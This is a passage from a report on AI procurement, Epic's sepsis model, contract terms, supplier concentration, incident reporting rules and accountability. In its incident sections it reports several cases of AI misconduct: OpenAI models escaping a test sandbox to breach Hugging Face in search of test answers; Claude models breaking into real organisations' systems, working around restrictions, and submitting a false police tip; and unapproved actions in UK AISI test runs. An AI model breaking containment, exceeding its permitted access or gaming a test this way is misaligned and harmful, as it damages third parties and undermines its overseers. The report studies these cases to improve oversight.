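| Launch | How staff react and what happens to the people affected | Whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere |
| Update | A release note and any change in the results | What changed in the model |
| Exit | The cost of a replacement | Which copies of the buyer's data remain, and what later models learned from them |

Buyers know their own needs best, and they can use that knowledge before they talk to a supplier. For example, a hospital can count the sepsis patients its staff treated late. An alert could help those patients, because it adds very little for someone already on antibiotics.

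Most large companies also have a purchasing process they can use for AI. Its questionnaires typically cover price, data security and whether the supplier is likely to stay in business. A supplier could answer all of these questions well and still sell a hospital a model that works badly on its patients. For a prediction model, a better question is exactly what it learned to predict.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested Epic's sepsis model, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when they would recognise them.

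### The test at Michigan

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and staff had already given most of them timely antibiotics. The other 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 patients flagged.

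The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. Here, it is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half of what Epic had reported.

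Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers have "complete transparency" into it.

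The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, since finding even a few of them sooner might justify many false alarms if a nurse can check each alarm quickly. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a hospital that bought the model because of the higher figures would have been disappointed under either definition.

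### Why a model does worse somewhere new

A prediction model learns patterns from the hospitals that supplied its data, but other hospitals treat different patients. A fever and a fast heartbeat stand out in a healthy 30-year-old, but many patients on a cancer ward have both for reasons other than sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers at three universities found Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

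Staff habits also differ between organizations. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, a model trained on that hospital's records can learn to treat the order as a warning. At a hospital where everyone gets the test on arrival, the order doesn't indicate that a doctor was worried.

Independent tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In one of the worst results, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments and typically gave no advance warning (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

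Some of the variation comes from testing methods. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, who are fairly easy to tell apart from very sick patients. A buyer who sees a high figure should therefore ask which patients the supplier counted.

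### What Epic changed

Epic released the second version in 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital train it further on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

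| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. But the right threshold varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

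The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

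Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using it and more than 100 still using the first. Four years after the Michigan study, still using the old model without checking it locally looks like neglect, though some of those organisations may have tested it and found that it worked for them.

### What to put in the contract

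A buyer can use the contract to get some of the information that only the supplier has. Testing rights let the buyer run the model on its own cases before paying and again after every change. The supplier should give notice of changes so that the buyer has time to test them, and ideally let it stay on the old version for a while. An incident clause requires the supplier to report serious faults, including those that other customers find, which the buyer would otherwise learn about late or never. Logs should record the input, the output and the model's version so that staff can later work out why the system did or did not flag a particular patient.

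A contract's liability cap limits what the supplier pays if things go wrong. Common Paper, a contract company, found that 96% of ordinary online software agreements in its data cap liability at one year's fees or a similar multiple of what the customer pays. With a cap of one year's fees, a hospital that pays $200,000 a year and loses $3 million because of a fault would bear $2.8 million itself, unless the claim falls under an exception.

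AI suppliers seem to offer worse contract terms than other software suppliers. Mack compared the two in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Term | AI suppliers | Online software suppliers generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
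| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customers' data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The supplier's promise that the product will perform as documented matters most here. Without it, a hospital whose model scores 0.63 when the information sheet indicated at least 0.76 may have no claim under the contract. Some suppliers also promise to cover customers' legal costs, but IAPP's *Contracting around AI* warns that such promises are narrow. The customer may have to follow the product's instructions exactly, and may even have to cover the supplier against claims that arise from the customer's own use.

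Mack gives no sample size, and a large bank can often negotiate better terms than a supplier first offers. Published figures on testing rights, change notices, incident notices and logs are harder to find. TermScout leaves AI clauses out of its ratings because the market has not settled on normal terms, according to its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*. So a purchasing manager who asks for 30 days' notice of a model change can't easily tell whether the request is routine or ambitious.

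### Launch, updates and exit

The safest way to launch a model is to run it silently first. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to doctors or nurses. A silent test can't affect patients' care, and it lets the hospital choose the score that will trigger an alert before staff start receiving alerts.

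A model can also become a nuisance after launch without any change to its code. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. But nurses at Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. It could act within weeks because staff reported the problem and somebody had the authority to switch the model off.

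When a supplier updates a model, the buyer should test it again. Hospitals could choose when to move to the second version of Epic's model. Companies that use a general-purpose model over the internet often have less choice, because suppliers retire old versions on their own timetable. A company may have to retest a customer service assistant several times a year, and should include that work in the cost when deciding whether to buy.

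Leaving a supplier is harder than planning to leave. The buyer needs its data and logs in a usable form, a replacement, and staff who can do the work by hand in the meantime. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts and keep treating patients, but replacing the whole record system would take a hospital years. Epic had 42% of the US market for acute care hospitals in 2024, according to TechTarget. A hospital that is unhappy with one model is unlikely to threaten to leave over it.

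### AI inside software the company already owns

Epic's sepsis model came with its medical record system, so a hospital could turn it on without a new purchase. The original contract might not cover the model's accuracy or changes to it, because the hospital was buying a record system when it signed.

Hospitals usually get predictive models from outside suppliers. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the supplier of their record system, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital could say yes after testing only some of its models.

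There are good reasons to use a built-in model, since it already has access to the patient's data and nurses don't have to open another program. But the company should treat switching it on as a purchase. It can forbid administrators to enable an AI feature until the feature has an owner listed in the AI register. Missing contract terms will usually have to wait until renewal, when the supplier could lose the contract. Mass General Brigham's silent test was also of a built-in model, so a hospital can test such a model thoroughly even if the model never went through procurement.

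### Depending on the same few suppliers

A company may buy AI from ten software firms that all rely on the same underlying model. If that model fails or its developer withdraws it, all ten products may stop at once. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down together 0.01% of the time. If every failure comes from a model they share, both will be down together 1% of the time, and the second supplier is no use as a backup.

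In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that banks and funds were concentrating their activities with a few American AI suppliers. It recommended that they map these dependencies and arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions (Paperjam, *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*). According to the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), outside suppliers caused a third of financial firms' technology failures (reported in Walker 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

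The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, and report major incidents. Every contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. Contracts for important functions must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and enough time to move the work elsewhere if the contract ends. These rules give a small bank a legal basis for demanding terms it might never win by bargaining.

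The law requires suppliers of important functions to give notice of developments that could seriously affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. Those levels often measure whether a system is running and how quickly it responds. An update could make an AI model's answers less accurate without changing either measure, so the supplier might not have to report it. To cover such updates, the bank would need to write accuracy into the contract.

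European regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the regulators used the firms' registers to identify the suppliers the financial system depends on. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the 19 they chose include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. Britain has a similar regime. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that Britain had named nine suppliers by November, none of them a specialist AI developer. In both places, financial firms remain responsible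 for the risks from their suppliers.

US bank regulators rely more on guidance. Their 2023 joint guidance covers planning a supplier relationship, checking the supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, a bank that can't get the terms it wants should work out what risk that leaves and consider using another supplier or doing the work itself. Separately, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators expect banks to validate the models they buy even if the supplier withholds the code, but that expectation doesn't cover generative AI.

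Four banking trade groups proposed changes to the 2023 approach in May 2026 (Consumer Bankers Association, *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026). Independent Banker's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* describes banks with hundreds or thousands of suppliers and a "structural dependence" on a small number of them. The groups have an interest in lighter duties, but they are right that the problem has changed. If a thousand banks send the same questionnaire to the same AI company, the last replies add almost nothing to the first, and no single bank has much power to make the company change. Direct supervision by regulators suits such a supplier better than separate checks by each bank.

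### Whether a specialist is safer

Many managers would rather buy a model from a specialist than trust one built in-house. Epic developed its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, far more than most hospitals could collect. A specialist can also afford engineers and security staff, and it hears about faults from many customers. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is the best evidence for this view, because Epic corrected several of the first version's weaknesses and hundreds of hospitals could benefit.

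However, the same specialist also made the first version. Despite its size, it made a poor choice of what to predict and spread that choice to hundreds of hospitals, while a bad model from a small in-house team would have affected only one.

Some hospitals have also built better models themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally scored below leading alternatives such as Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. Researchers tested those models on different patients, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Duke is also a large research institution, and a rural hospital with two data analysts could not expect to do as well. In banking, the OCC, a US regulator, observed in *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025) that some small banks had set up in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable, without considering whether their risks justified the expense.

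A company can avoid much of this difficulty by buying the model and testing it in-house. Testing a model takes far fewer people than building one, and the company already has what it needs most for testing, its own record of what happened. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built some of their own models were more likely to test the ones they used, as were hospitals with higher profit margins. Expertise and money both seem to matter, and a company that buys all its models may lose the people who would know how to test them.

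Small buyers could share the work of testing. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial of Duke's model, this time in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group. A small hospital could look for a test done on similar patients, then check whether the results hold for a few hundred of its own cases.

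## How incidents come to light and what the records show

Researchers at the University of Michigan learned how poorly Epic's sepsis model worked by comparing its alerts with patients' records. Most known AI failures come to light less methodically, when a customer complains, a car crashes or somebody reads an old log. Many others never come to light, and the public records contain a small and unrepresentative share of those that do.

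### From a wrong answer to a database entry

Suppose a bank's AI assistant tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a fee. She does, and the bank charges her a $400 fee. Several people have to act before this becomes a public record of an AI incident.

1. Someone has to notice the mistake. The customer may pay the fee and assume that she misunderstood.
2. Someone has to recognise that AI was involved. She may tell the call centre only that "the bank" promised there would be no fee.
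3. The employee who takes the complaint has to pass it to whoever is responsible for the assistant. Refunding the $400 is quicker.
4. The bank has to tell a regulator or the public, which it will rarely do unless a rule requires it.
5. The editors of an incident database have to hear about it, usually from a news story.

Suppose 1,000 incidents like this happen at a group of banks in a year. The banks detect 500 of them, recognise AI's part in 200, and escalate 100. They report 30 of the escalated cases, and 10 of those reach a database.

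| Stage | Incidents left |
|---|---|
| Happened | 1,000 |
| Detected | 500 |
| Recognised as involving AI | 200 |
| Escalated | 100 |
| Reported outside the bank | 30 |
| Entered in a public database | 10 |

If the banks trained call centre staff to ask customers where they got their information, they might recognise 80% of incidents rather than 40%. The database would then hold 20 incidents instead of 10, and the banks would look twice as dangerous even though their customers were no worse off.

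These percentages are invented, but real cases go unrecorded at the same points. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, carmakers may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car with driver assistance unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the crash may go uncounted if the owner doesn't mention that the system was on.

AI companies miss incidents too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The two organisations it reached had not noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some runs, and in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about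 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Why an AI failure becomes a complaint

A bank's complaint system is usually much older than its AI. It sorts cases by product and problem, such as "loan: disputed fee", because those categories tell staff how to resolve them, but they don't show whether AI was involved. An IT department's fault log can also miss AI errors because it mainly records whether a system was running, and the assistant in the example was running normally when it gave the wrong answer.

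Staff also have little reason to choose a more alarming label. If an employee calls the disputed fee an AI incident, the risk team, the lawyers and the supplier may all get involved, and the customer may wait longer for her refund. Sometimes the label is also debatable. If the assistant quoted an out-of-date page on the bank's website, the bank could reasonably call the mistake a publishing error. A company that doesn't regard a system as AI, as Cigna doesn't with PxDx, has no reason to record the system's mistakes as AI failures.

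This complicates the inheritance hypothesis. A bank with an established complaint system probably catches more of its AI assistant's mistakes than a young technology company would, because customers know where to complain and staff must answer them. But the same system can record one fault as hundreds of separate complaints. If 300 customers dispute the same fee and 20 employees each refund 15 of them, the bank may not notice that the assistant is still giving the wrong answer.

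A bank could reduce this problem cheaply by adding a question to its complaint form about whether an automated system gave the advice or made the decision, with a link to that system's entry in the AI register. It could also search last year's complaints for words such as "chatbot".

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026).

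Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped it, and the company published an account on 16 July. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record. At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July.

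Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools for analysing an attack. A retailer or a hospital might have recorded the same event as an ordinary hack by unknown attackers. Only OpenAI could confirm that its models were responsible, so identifying them depended on its willingness to disclose this.

OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs, which suggests a problem with escalation as well as detection. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is centralising its incident response. During its review, it also kept finding smaller cases, including four accounts on other services that the models had used during the same incident. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

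The disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI named its models, and cites OpenAI's announcement as the reason. Meta later reported similar events.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

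Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from reaching any investigator, which prevented harm to the investigation. But the message was the only trace of the incident, and nothing about it would have led the police to an AI company.

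Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had worked around a restriction or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

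The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The criticism is reasonable, since a more plausible tip might have got past the filter and wasted detectives' time for weeks. Even so, it's hard to think of an insurer or a retailer that has published a comparable list of minor failures that outsiders hadn't noticed. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to protect their systems and because they asked it to. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't easily check the company's account of the harm.

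### What companies have to report

The main reporting rules differ in whom they cover and in how bad things have to get before a company must report.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports | 106 named carmakers, suppliers and operators | A crash with automated driving or driver assistance on in the previous 30 seconds, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days; less serious driverless crashes by the 15th of the next month | In force; NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation |
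| EU financial rules (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident, judged by such things as customers affected, length and cost | Four hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller reports follow | In force since January 2025 |
| US bank notification rule | Banks | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank's operations | 36 hours after the bank determines this | In force |
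| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most powerful models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with a legal duty |
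| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Due from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |

A short reporting deadline helps little if the countdown starts long after the incident. Under the EU's high-risk rules, it starts only once a provider has linked the incident to its AI system or found a link reasonably likely. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. If a 15-day rule had covered the false police tip and Anthropic had found the tip in late September, the company could have met the deadline and the police would still have waited nearly 12 weeks.

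Under the crash-reporting rule in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A carmaker that waits for its engineers to finish an investigation can therefore miss the reporting deadline. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

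The order also has gaps. The 2025 version ended the requirement to file a report in months without a crash, so an empty record may now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it heard of none. NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). That is unfortunate for safety culture, because near misses are far more common than deaths and reveal many of the same faults. The order is still the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) told the agency.

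Under the financial rules, whether a bank must report an incident depends mostly on disruption to its services. It may have to report within hours if its payment system fails for an afternoon, but may not have to report at all if its assistant gives wrong advice for six months. The AI Act comes closer to covering wrong decisions, because it classes credit scoring as high-risk, and a model that unlawfully discriminated could count as a breach of fundamental rights. The bank would have to report this if it built the model itself, since that makes it the provider. If it bought the model, it would have to tell the supplier, among others. But an ordinary customer service assistant isn't high-risk, so the $400 fee would fall outside this rule too.

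The false police tip plainly doesn't meet SB 53's very high threshold, and the Hugging Face breach probably doesn't either, since it injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The EU code fits the breach better because it covers serious cyberattacks. California keeps individual reports confidential. Its emergency services office is due to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, which may show how often developers report, but readers won't be able to use them to compare developers.

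### What the public databases contain

Outside the car industry, most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases built on news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, started in 2020 and passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. People submit cases, and editors check them and record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

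The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to scan news stories from around the world, group those about the same event, and separate incidents that caused harm from hazards that might have. It can log more cases in a busy month than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2024. MIT's AI Incident Tracker draws on the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort the cases by type of risk and severity. Anyone who cites both the tracker and the database as evidence of a trend is therefore largely counting the same incidents twice.

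| Record | Where cases come from | Scale | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Companies with a legal duty to report | About 9,100 new reports expected a year | Near misses, and crashes the maker never hears about |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors, mainly using news stories | 233 incidents for 2024 | Failures nobody writes about |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Up to several hundred cases a month | The same, plus events the software misreads |
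| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Depends on that database | The same as that database |

NHTSA expects to receive about 40 times as many reports a year from one industry as the AI Incident Database recorded for all industries in 2024, which suggests that a legal duty to report greatly increases the number of reports. The comparison is rough, because companies have to report crashes even if the automation worked properly.

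Large technology companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI appear often in the AI Incident Database, and so do unidentified scammers who used AI to imitate someone's voice or face. Banks and insurers appear much less, but this doesn't show that their AI is safer, because a breakdown by sector mostly reflects which incidents journalists can see. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine makes a good news story, while an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses a loan may not know that a model was involved.

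The databases also mix different kinds of responsibility. If a retailer makes a mistake setting up a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, an editor may list OpenAI as the developer and the retailer as the deployer. Counting every case that names OpenAI would then make OpenAI look worse for the retailer's mistake. To compare adopting companies with AI companies, a researcher would have to read each entry and exclude deliberate misuse by criminals, which is little evidence about either kind of company.

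### Why counts can't rank companies

Suppose three carmakers sell driver-assistance systems and report their crashes honestly. They differ in how far their customers drive with the system on and in how well their cars send crash data to the company.

| Carmaker | Crashes reported | Miles with the system on | Reported crashes per 100 million miles | Share of crashes it hears about | True crashes per 100 million miles |
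|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 900 million | 10 | 90% | 11 |
| B | 30 | 150 million | 20 | 75% | 27 |
| C | 12 | 80 million | 15 | 20% | 75 |

After adjusting for crashes that each company never learns about, C's crash rate is nearly seven times A's. C has the lowest raw count because it gets the least data from its cars, while A has the highest. B has the most reported crashes per mile. If regulators or journalists ranked carmakers by raw count, C would have a good reason not to improve its data links.

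NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed for the third column, although it can ask for it in an investigation. The agency calls its order an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 crashes of vehicles with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025, or about 370 a year. The agency now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of such vehicles a year. The two figures come from different methods, and there are now many more robotaxis, so the increase doesn't show that each mile has become more dangerous.

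Even a rate can mislead if it divides by the wrong measure of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unapproved actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%). Anthropic's July search found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is about 5,000 times the second, although the counts are close.

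The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models' behaviour. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained access, and in most of them it may never have done so. The useful denominator is the number of occasions when the failure could have happened. For the bank's assistant, that would be the number of questions about early repayment rather than all its conversations.

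### Who found the failure and how long disclosure took

Eight cases allow a rough comparison between adopting companies and AI companies. Each has a known date or period and a public account, and it is known who found the problem. Requiring a public account excludes any failure that a company found, fixed and kept to itself.

| Case | Who found the failure | Time until they found it | Time until the first public account |
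|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | People at the scene | None | About a day |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian, October 2023 | A Cruise engineer | Hours | 22 days |
| Cigna's denial of a blood test, autumn 2021 | The patient | Until he received the denial | About 18 months |
| Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, 2018–19 | The university's researchers | Until they analysed the records | About 20 months after the study period |
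| Air Canada's chatbot giving wrong refund advice, November 2022 | The customer | Until the airline refused the refund | About 15 months |
| OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Days | Seven days after it began |
| Claude's break-ins during tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | Six days after Anthropic found them |
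| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | Under 12 weeks | 83 days |

In the first five cases, which involve companies that adopted AI, how an incident came to light seems to depend mostly on the kind of harm. A crash is obvious to everyone nearby. When a system gave bad advice or refused a claim, the customer had to find the mistake, and more than a year passed before journalists or a tribunal made it public.

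The time a company takes to tell people about a failure is better evidence of its safety culture than the time it takes to notice. Noticing depends heavily on logs, sensors and staff, but once somebody knows, they have to decide whether to tell others. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours, but the public learned of it three weeks later. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins it first disclosed. Within three days it had told the affected organisations it could reach, and it told the public three days after that.

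AI companies also have the advantage of keeping transcripts, a practice that adopting companies could copy. Anthropic could search for incidents months later because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. A bank can do the same only if it or its supplier stores what the bank's assistant told each customer. An insurer that keeps its claim files could already search them for wrong denials, though a patient's file may not record what the software suggested.

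A set this small can show that something is possible, such as a company detecting a failure quickly and still not disclosing it, but not how often this happens or whether AI companies are generally more open. The three AI company cases all became public within three months of one another, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, so they are not really independent. They also come from tests, where admitting a failure may damage a company less than it would after harm to a paying customer. Adding a single case could change the impression. Including Sullivan & Cromwell, where the opposing lawyers found the invented citations, would make the adopting companies look a little worse.

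Public disclosure can also help companies that had no part in the incident. Reuters reports that US banks placed restrictions on their own agents after the Hugging Face breach, including limits on how long an agent can keep working and on its access to passwords.

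## Who answers when AI causes harm

When people ask who is responsible for a publicly known AI failure, they may mean who caused the harm, who must pay for it, or who inside the company has to explain what went wrong and correct it. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan because an analyst, who has since left, mislabelled some data. The analyst caused the harm, the bank may owe compensation, and the head of lending will probably have to explain the refusal to a regulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate. A company that confuses them may pay the claim and never look for the fault.

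### Many hands

Failures rarely have a single cause. The developer who didn't check the labels, the validator who approved the model and the executive who set the launch date could all share the blame for the refused loan. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible.

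Blaming only the company doesn't solve the problem, because it treats everyone inside as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson would hold individuals responsible if they helped cause the harm and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, because it would excuse everyone in turn. He also doesn't let executives plead ignorance of a particular mistake if they should have known that such mistakes were likely, for instance because the company rewarded staff for finishing quickly.

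Even then, the harm may be far greater than any one person's wrongdoing. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everybody will know whom to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friendly colleagues. He also thinks that adding the duty to somebody's existing job isn't enough, though many companies staff AI oversight this way.

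### The operator in Tempe

Without such an arrangement, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of "the nearest human operator", who may have had little control over it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the plane than flying it. They misread the situation and stalled the plane. French investigators also cited the plane's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

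Elish predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones too. She wrote this before prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

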